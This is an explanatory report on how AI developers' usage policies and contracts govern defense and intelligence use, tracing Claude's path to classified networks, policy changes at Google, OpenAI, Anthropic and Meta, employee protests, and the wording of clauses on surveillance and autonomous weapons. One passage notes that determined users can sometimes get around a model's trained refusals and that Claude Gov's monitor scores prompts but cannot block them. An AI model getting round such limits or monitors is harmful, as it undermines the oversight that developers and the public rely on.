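# How AI developers write and enforce usage terms for defense and intelligence customers

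## How AI models reach defense and intelligence customers

Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy AI models from the same companies that sell them to offices and schools. Most of these are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, summarize documents, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers usually sell them under a usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses and binds a customer only through a contract. Developers and defense customers have argued mostly over two uses, mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mass domestic surveillance is the large-scale collection or analysis of information about people inside their own country. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action after someone activates them.

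Most of what the public knows about these terms concerns the United States, and much of it involves one developer, Anthropic, and one customer, the Pentagon. The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, on President Donald Trump's order, though an official change needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic sued the government in March 2026 after refusing to accept "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the vendor. An outsider can use the papers from that lawsuit to trace most of the path that Anthropic's model, Claude, takes from the company to a government user.

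### From training to a classified network

Anthropic trains Claude on a very large dataset and then trains it further to behave as the company wants, which includes refusing some requests. For national security customers, it makes separate models called Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a custom version of Claude that was fine-tuned (given further, narrower training) for classified networks. Anthropic's June 2025 announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, says the models better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages that matter to the agencies, and cybersecurity data, and refuse less often when the material is classified. A model built for the public has reason to refuse to work with a document marked secret, but intelligence analysts read such documents as a routine part of their job.

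Government users typically reach the model through a platform partner, a contractor or cloud company whose system their agency already uses. In November 2024, Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the data-analytics company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, in which Palantir's platform runs Claude and Amazon hosts it. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

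The Maven Smart System, command-and-control software that the military uses in targeting, is one such platform. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the US military and its allies, although taxpayers paid for its development. The system holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. Its tools for working with that data include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which officers use through Palantir's product.

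The government must approve the system that hosts a model before an agency can run the model on it. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's common security approval for cloud services. The Pentagon adds its own "impact levels", which rank hosting environments by the sensitivity of their data. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, Level 6 goes up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Level 7 lies above that. Claude gained authorization at FedRAMP's "High" grade and at Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Anthropic also needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. These approvals concern security and don't determine what an agency may do with the model.

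The last step is deployment on a classified network, a government computer network cut off from the public internet and open only to people with security clearance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to reach these networks. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) that Claude Gov could run in top secret environments, citing a person familiar with the product.

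The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role in deployment is only to provide the model to the Pentagon or to a primary defense contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback. A deployed model does not change unless a newly trained one replaces it, and the replacement goes through testing again.

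This route was closing for Claude by the autumn of 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the move off Anthropic's models on classified systems was about 90% complete and that the Maven work had switched months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, September 11, 2026). Other developers' models have replaced Claude on the same platforms.

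### Who has a contract with whom

The contracts follow the same chain as the software. An agency signs with a prime contractor, the company responsible to the government for the whole job. The prime contractor signs with the developer, or with a cloud company that offers the developer's model. A contract ordinarily binds only those who sign it, and a developer two steps away may have no agreement with the agency whose staff use its model. For the developer's terms to bind the agency, the prime contractor has to include them in its own contract with the government. If it doesn't, the developer can complain to the contractor but has no obvious contractual claim against the agency.

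Anthropic appears to have supplied the Pentagon mainly through other companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's platform partners were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for military work. In an internal memorandum complaining about Anthropic's conduct, Michael cited the terms of the company's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Anthropic may also have had direct contracts, because its legal complaint referred to terms in "its existing contracts with the government", without listing those contracts.

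In some cases, the developer isn't even a subcontractor. A defense contractor can use Claude under an ordinary commercial license to write software, and then deliver only the software. The Justice Department treated this as a separate case when it explained to the court the scope of the supply chain risk designation of Anthropic, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain national security systems. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note on the website of the law firm Wiley, summarizes the government's position that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a coding tool in this way, even for a national security system.

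### The July 2025 awards and GenAI.mil

Developers supplied the Pentagon through partners before they contracted with it directly. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. The government could spend up to $200 million under each award. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps for its user. Anthropic's award was its first direct agreement with the office and covered finding suitable uses and eventually designing a prototype. Its model Claude had been on classified systems through partners since 2024.

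The awards left the intermediaries in place. The same announcement listed the systems that Pentagon staff were then using to access language models: an Army workspace powered by Ask Sage, the department's Advana data platform, Maven, and a set of "edge" nodes that bring AI to data outside the main data centers. A developer could hold a direct award and still reach most of its military users under a contract signed by someone else.

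In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified Level 6 and Level 7 networks "for lawful operational use". The list in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* does not include Anthropic, and the companies on it have different roles in supplying AI. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) develop models, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide hosting, and Nvidia is best known for chips.

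GenAI.mil, a web portal launched in December 2025, is the route most Pentagon staff see. It offers commercial chatbots to the department's roughly 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, with clearance at Level 5, so the portal handles sensitive but unclassified work such as planning documents, logistics and travel forms. The Pentagon had also meant to add Claude, and the dispute about "any lawful use" began in the talks over adding it.

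Use of the portal has grown quickly, though the counts don't agree. The Pentagon reported 1.3 million users in May 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that on September 22 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, put the total at 1.7 million, of whom about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published two days later, gives a one-week figure that exceeds Mazol's total for the portal since its launch. Both figures are far higher than the roughly 80,000 people who, according to Mazol, used generative AI in the department at the start of 2025. Mazol also said that frontier models would spread to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programs, which are even more restricted.

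### Three layers of limits on a model

A model's training sets the first limit on its use. If a developer trains a model to refuse a kind of request, that training still applies wherever the model is deployed, including on a classified network, although a determined user can sometimes get around it.

The safety stack is the set of classifiers, filters and monitors that run separately from the model and check its inputs and outputs. On the commercial version of Claude, these safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safety stack is much more limited. It has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

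A usage policy becomes binding only when a contract makes it so. By January 2026, the version of Anthropic's policy that the Pentagon's partners had accepted was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those were Anthropic's red lines, meaning uses that a developer says it will not permit whatever the customer offers.

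Limits built into a model work differently from limits written into a contract. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had broken no rule, but it was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, which was the wrong version for its job. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A contract term can't make a model refuse a prompt; somebody has to notice a breach and act on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model.

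### Limits in law and Pentagon policy

The government must also follow rules that vendors did not write, which apply whatever a vendor's usage policy allows. Under an "any lawful use" term, these rules are nearly the only limits on how the government can use a model.

The main rule on weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in a July 6, 2026 letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth that no law does either. She also asked whether the department planned to modify the directive, which it can do because the directive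 is internal policy.

More law governs surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and for many searches the government needs a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause. Courts have traditionally given less protection to information a person has handed to a company such as a bank.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, covers spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States, and generally requires an order from a special court before the government can wiretap someone there. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which let agencies target foreigners abroad without an individual order for each, with the help of American communications companies. Agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, a practice lawyers call incidental collection.

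Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence gathering that FISA leaves out, especially abroad. It lets agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. A president can amend it without Congress.

Data bought from brokers, including location records gathered from phone apps, fits awkwardly under the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of a customer's movements. That case involved compelled disclosure, and government lawyers have argued that buying what anyone else could buy is not a search. FISA mostly covers interception and compelled disclosure, not ordinary purchases. The procedures under Executive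 Order 12333 do apply when an intelligence agency buys data on Americans, but they are more permissive about information anyone can buy. Whether mass analysis of such data amounts to unlawful surveillance is therefore still disputed, and language models make that analysis far cheaper than it was when these rules developed.

The Pentagon regularly buys vast commercial datasets that include personal data on Americans, according to Warren, who calls this incidental collection too. The label is wrong because incidental collection happens while monitoring foreigners, and these purchases are deliberate. Still, surveillance laws cover this practice least well.

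How much a developer's terms add to these rules depends on their wording and on whether anyone can enforce them. The evidence on both comes from published policies, the few contract passages that have become public, government rules and bills, court records, and the arguments of lawyers and politicians. Evidence on enforcement also comes from technical facts about deployment and from the experience of cloud companies and export-control officials who tried to hold customers to similar promises. The largest gap in the evidence is that most of the contracts are secret. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight May 2026 agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. She wrote that the department had until then given Congress no details of their substance beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

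## Published policies on military use and how they changed

Besides their contracts, the large developers publish rules. Some are usage policies for customers, and others are principles, or promises about the company's own conduct, such as what it will refuse to build. Google made its best-known military pledge as a principle, so it never bound a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic put their limits in usage policies.

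### Google

In September 2017 Google took a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google supplied software that identified objects in low-resolution video. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the company to cancel the contract, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

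On June 7, 2018, Google published seven principles and a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and any other technology meant mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also included "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", which was a weaker promise because Google would decide what the norms were.

In the same post, Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google Cloud's chief executive wrote the same day that the company would honor the Maven contract but not seek follow-on work (Greene, 2018, *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*). She also conceded that Google could not control everything customers later did with its technology.

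Google's pledges lasted almost seven years. The *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprinted them, with a note that the list "may evolve". Google also reported more than 500 internal reviews under the principles that year, over twice as many as the year before. Reviewers paid particular attention to fields including government work and surveillance.

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its 2018 AI principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. The new *AI Principles* commit the company to projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks, and to "appropriate human oversight". They keep some of the old language but make the commitment weaker. Google said in 2018 that it would not build technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, whereas it now promises oversight and due diligence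 to "align with" those principles.

Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that Google had not explained how it would do that, and called the move away from explicit prohibitions deeply concerning. Its criticism of the new text is fair, but it overstated the 2018 pledge by describing it as covering AI whose primary purpose was surveillance. Google had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms.

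Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* on December 17, 2024, and that version was still in place in August 2026. The policy has no clause on weapons. It bars customers from facilitating violence, spreading malware, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm.

### OpenAI

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples (Biddle, 2024, *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT*). The version that took effect that day did not mention the military. It prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm.

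OpenAI's changelog describes the January 2024 revision only as clearer and more specific to each service. A spokesperson told Army Technology that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools, and that it wasn't clear whether the ban on "military" uses allowed this. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI removed the whole ban on military uses when an exception for defensive work would have solved the same problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's spokesperson would not comment on whether the remaining ban on harming others excluded military use in general.

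In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) described a formal process for approving uses it had previously prohibited, in which its product policy and national security teams review each proposed national security use. By October 2025, the weapons clause in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had become more explicit, barring "weapons development, procurement, or use" and specifying that this included conventional weapons.

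OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, keep the weapons clause and require OpenAI's approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. OpenAI may also exempt particular partners from some restrictions, case by case, for an approved use under set conditions. However, every national security customer must accept the limits in separate principles that OpenAI published in July 2026. These rule out mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, and high-stakes decisions made without appropriate human judgment, including decisions to use force.

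In those principles, OpenAI defines the surveillance it won't support as including "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people inside a country. An agency that buys location data from a broker and analyzes it under its own approved procedures could argue that its work is authorized and constrained. It would still face some limits, because the principles also rule out using AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, or to retaliate against people for exercising their rights.

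On weapons, the principles require people to decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, for how long and in what area, but they do not require a human decision about each action. An autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets within those limits could therefore qualify. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in early 2026, it listed a simpler red line that, read literally, is stricter: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the company's contract restrictions consistent with the principles. The principles, which came after the announcement, set a standard close to the one in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which also relies on the word "appropriate".

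### Anthropic

Anthropic kept a strict public policy and wrote exceptions for selected government customers. In mid-2024 it announced contract terms that let some agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity. The restrictions on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. At first, the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower grade on the company's scale of model risk.

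Anthropic's general policy became more detailed over the same period. Anthropic (2025) added a section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure, effective September 15, 2025. That month, Gizmodo contrasted Anthropic's surveillance rules with OpenAI's rule at the time against "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might have permitted any legal monitoring.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* barred customers from designing weapons and from building or operating software for targeting, fire control or engagement. Its surveillance section prohibited tracking people without their consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data", which would cover records bought from a broker. The same clause listed "battlefield management" alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. Together, these terms would rule out much ordinary military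 work.

Anthropic may sign contracts with certain governments that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The clause sets no minimum restrictions, and the public policy doesn't say that a contract must keep even Anthropic's two red lines. OpenAI's public text is less strict on weapons and surveillance in general, but it states which limits an exception can't remove.

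### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and DeepSeek

Meta released its Llama models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run without Meta's further involvement. The Llama license prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced an exception for US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. The announcement came days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an earlier Llama model despite the license. Meta kept the prohibition for everyone else, though it later extended the exception to allied governments.

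xAI had less to change. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the public terms of five developers as they stood in November 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category prohibiting weapons development, and only those two had one for surveillance and criminal justice. xAI had neither. Nor did DeepSeek, the one developer in the comparison from outside the United States, whose terms send disputes to Hangzhou, China. The categories are coarse. Google got no mark for attacks on computer systems, for example, although its policy prohibits phishing and malware.

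Microsoft and Amazon had backed military sales since at least October 2018, a few months after Google's pledge. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote then that the company would keep supplying the US military, and Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, publicly said much the same. Both companies also host other developers' models and set their own rules for using them. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud agree to a Microsoft code of conduct. By 2025, Amazon's cloud division barred customers from using its AI services for a lethal function without human authorization or control.

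### The public rules compared

The table lists the public rules that apply to customers and leaves out any terms a government has negotiated privately. A dash marks a point that Davidson and colleagues did not compare.

| Developer and date of text | Weapons | Surveillance | Intelligence analysis | Cyber operations | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bars design, production and targeting software | Bars tracking people without consent | No separate rule, but the tracking ban covers much of it | Bars intrusion without the system owner's permission | Yes, by contract, with no stated minimum |
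| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bars development, procurement and use | Bars monitoring or profiling people without authorization | Needs OpenAI's approval | Bars breaching other people's systems | Yes, case by case, within its national security principles |
| Google, December 2024 text, in place August 2026 | No specific rule | Bars tracking people without consent | No specific rule | Bars malware, phishing and disruption | Possible for any customer if public benefit outweighs harm |
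| Meta, Llama license, 2024 | Bars military and warfare uses | Bars espionage | Bars espionage | Bars malicious code | Yes, for US agencies, their contractors and some allies |
| xAI, November 2025 | No specific category | No specific category | – | No specific category | – |
| DeepSeek, November 2025 | No specific category | No specific category | – | Bars compromising computer systems | – |

Developers changed their policies on military use in different ways. OpenAI came closest to moving from a ban on a sector to bans on named uses when it replaced "military and warfare" with a list of harms and an approval process. Anthropic also focuses on uses rather than sectors, and states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". Meta kept its ban on the sector but exempted certain customers. Google had never refused to work with the military, but it had banned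 two named uses, which its policy no longer named after a 2025 change.

At Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, more came to depend on the company's own decision about a particular customer or project. OpenAI approves each use, Anthropic judges whether safeguards are adequate, and Google weighs benefits against risks. Readers of Google's 2018 list could tell that it excluded weapons projects, but nobody outside the company can apply the 2025 test because the result depends on how Google does the weighing. OpenAI's 2026 principles partly reverse this trend, since they cover force and surveillance in far more detail than its 2024 policy did.

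### Why the policies changed

On the day Google made the change, its *Responsible AI* cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments working together to support national security. OpenAI made a similar case in October 2024, on the day the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI. By July 2026, OpenAI was arguing that democracies shouldn't go without AI tools while their adversaries use them with no commitment to rights or the rule of law.

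These views may well be sincere, but they also justify entering a large market, and the published statements aren't enough to tell the two motives apart. The timing of Google's change helps a little. Commercial rivalry alone doesn't explain it, because Microsoft and Amazon were already competing for defense work in 2018 and Google kept its pledges until 2025. By then, language models had become general-purpose products that a military could buy off the shelf, so a developer with a restrictive policy stood to lose more business than a single specialized project like Maven.

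Government demand also played a part. OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it removed its military ban, and Anthropic based its first exceptions on what agencies wanted to do. Neither company has described this as government pressure. In 2026, the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and punished Anthropic for refusing. That pressure helps explain why companies signed the later contracts, but it can't explain the earlier policy changes at OpenAI, Google and Meta, which came well before it.

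Anthropic is the main evidence against the view that the outcome was inevitable. It faced the same competitors and the same customer, and it sold to intelligence agencies earlier than most, but it kept detailed bans in its public policy and two red lines in its government terms.

### Employee protest in 2018 and 2026

Employee pressure produced Google's weapons pledge, so a loss of that pressure might explain why the pledge disappeared. The best comparison with the Maven petition is from April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 employees sent a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. They argued that refusing was the only way to prevent misuse. Eight years earlier, about 4,000 employees had signed the Maven petition,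 from a workforce roughly half as large.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, according to a researcher at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Google went ahead and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. In 2018, it had let the Maven contract lapse.

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said the response was weaker partly because layoffs and cost-cutting had made workers less secure. She said Google had also made it harder to organize by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because management had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. If so, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees would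 have objected.

Google's choices had also changed. In 2018 it could drop one contract and keep the rest of its government business. By 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's treatment showed what might happen to a company that refused. Employees could do little about either. Even their success in 2018 had changed only Google's own conduct, since Palantir took over the Maven work and the Pentagon has since turned it into a $13 billion program.

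Resignations continued after the deal. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a Google director had left over the Pentagon contracts. In October, research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she had joined to work on routing power through the electrical grid, and she stopped work the day after Google announced the classified contract, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Google's contracts with Israel.

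Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had tried to stop the deal from inside, also left. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Google removed part of the published principles in February 2025, so the claim can't be true of their wording.

Protest still has some effect. After OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement in early 2026, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and reopened negotiations on parts of it. OpenAI later held listening sessions with staff while it drafted the July 2026 principles. Because customers also took part in the campaign, its results can't be credited to employees alone. Weak employee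 pressure is therefore a reasonable explanation for why Google did not back down in 2026. It explains less about why Google rewrote its principles in 2025, because the company faced no comparable protest then.

### The drone-swarm contest

Google continued its internal reviews after it removed its weapons pledge, and at least one preceded a withdrawal from military work. The company had joined a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build technology that turns spoken commands into digital instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. On February 11, 2026, it told the government that it would not continue, giving a lack of resources as its official reason. Tom's Hardware reported in April that Bloomberg had reviewed internal records showing that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

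The sequence suggests that the review mattered, though Google has not said so publicly. It also fits the 2025 announcement, in which Google said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology. Control software for a drone swarm is custom work with an obvious military use. Gemini on a classified network, which Google agreed to supply about ten weeks later, is a general-purpose product. This explanation is an inference, because the reviewers' reasoning isn't public.

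The case is the best available evidence that a company can apply internal rules stricter than its published ones. It also shows how little the public learns when that happens, since Google gave a different reason at the time and an outsider could not have predicted the result from its principles. A future review could lead to the opposite decision without any change to the published text.

### What a public policy cannot show

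A negotiated contract can override a public policy with looser or stricter terms, so the public policy alone may not show what a military customer can do. Anthropic's public rules for Claude, for example, forbid breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, but its terms for the Pentagon's partners allowed offensive cyber operations.

The policies also don't show which exceptions a developer has granted. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual cases to form something like case law, but in its principles it promises to share that record only inside the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow. The agreements are hardly more open. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its Pentagon deal, so outsiders couldn't check the company's claims about the rest.

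When it announced that deal, OpenAI criticized other laboratories for reducing or removing other safeguards and relying on usage policies as their "primary safeguards in national security deployments." OpenAI had a commercial reason to contrast itself with them, but it is right that a written policy is a weak safeguard.

In October 2026, after the DeepMind resignations, a Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company reviews its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes following its acceptable use policy and AI Principles (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese-language account of the BBC's reporting). The 2018 AI Principles would have given employees a specific promise to compare with the Pentagon contract. The current principles don't rule out any military use by name, so Google can follow them and still sign a contract for "any lawful government purpose".

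## How limits are worded in government contracts

Little of the wording in these contracts is public, and the quality of the evidence varies. OpenAI published several clauses of its Pentagon agreement in February and March 2026. A court's findings of fact describe Anthropic's limits but don't reproduce the full clauses. For Google, outsiders have a few sentences that The Information, a technology news site, reported from a secret contract. For xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, little more than the phrase "any lawful purpose" is publicly known.

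The largest release of contract papers came from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted by the government, about the four July 2025 awards and their later amendments. All four companies agreed to refine their models for areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told the outlet that the papers cast some doubt on the limits the companies say they placed on the Pentagon. The phrase "autonomous systems" alone doesn't prove a conflict with those limits, because many autonomous systems, such as supply trucks and network defenses, aren't weapons.

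### Anthropic's two prohibitions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These prohibitions name specific uses without referring to any law, so they apply even when those uses are legal. The Pentagon's preferred term, "all lawful uses", would have allowed those uses whenever they were legal.

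Anthropic and the Pentagon have not published a definition of either phrase, but Amodei evidently counted analyzing data as surveillance, as well as collecting it. Fortune (2026) reported his argument that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each innocuous alone, into a full picture of any American's life.

Accounts of the weapons limit differ slightly. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, described a ban on autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Someone who approves a list of targets hours before an attack is arguably in that chain, but the attack might still count as autonomous warfare. The court's phrase is better evidence because the court listed it among the undisputed facts.

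Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, called the restrictions "just not workable". He also wrote that the military draws no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, according to emails from the court record that The Next Web (2026) described. The objection has some force because missile defenses may have to fire faster than a person can decide, and it isn't clear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covers them. Amodei replied in a January 2026 email that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military operates.

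According to Michael, Anthropic proposed on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander has good reason to object to having to call a supplier during an attack, even if the alternative is a flat ban.

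Anthropic and the Pentagon traded drafts until early March. Anthropic gave up all but two of its main restrictions, but Amodei complained that the Pentagon's wording seemed to "completely remove" those two, since American law permits some domestic surveillance. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the Pentagon reportedly agreed to follow these restrictions only "as appropriate", which would have let it decide when they applied.

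In a February 15 email published by Internal Tech Emails, Amodei told Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost "in the back and forth on legal language". On March 4, after the Pentagon had decided to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael replied to the company's latest draft, "I think we are very close here", but the parties never signed.

### OpenAI's clauses of February 28

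OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026 and published the main clauses the next day. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The published text also limits particular uses, but nearly every limit depends on a rule outside the contract.

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much the clause covers therefore depends on what those other rules require. The main one, Directive 3000.09, requires "human judgment", which may not mean the same thing as human control. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that no rule requires human control of a weapon that has passed the department's review, so the clause doesn't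 apply to it. OpenAI could answer that human judgment is a form of control, but even if it won that argument, the clause would forbid only what another rule already forbids. The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that existing rules reserve for a person.

For intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", with the qualifier "as consistent with these authorities". The legal term "U.S. persons" mainly means citizens and permanent residents.

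EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. Any agency that follows a written procedure is under some constraint, so the word might exclude almost nothing. An OpenAI spokesperson gave it a broader meaning, saying that the system could not collect or analyze Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", according to a Verge report that techyes reproduced. This promise is much clearer than the clause, and OpenAI could have asked the Pentagon to put it in the contract.

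Other critics objected to the laws on the list. Techdirt criticized Executive Order 12333 in particular as a poor safeguard. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, argued more broadly that these authorities have rarely prevented mass surveillance. The government used Executive Order 12333 for programs that collected data on millions of people, and used a provision of FISA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that Congress had never authorized the phone program. The government had treated the program as lawful for years by then, so a contract limiting use to "lawful purposes" would not have stopped it.

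The last published limit bars use of the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", so it too adds no restriction beyond existing law. The 1878 act restricts the use of the military to enforce civilian law.

### The additions of March 2

The February text of OpenAI's contract protected only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that this left location, browsing and financial data from data brokers "up for grabs". After a public backlash, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract, and on March 2 OpenAI published two more clauses.

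The first clause forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". These clauses improve on the February text by naming purchased data and by covering surveillance of a single person, since neither contains the word "mass" or "unconstrained".

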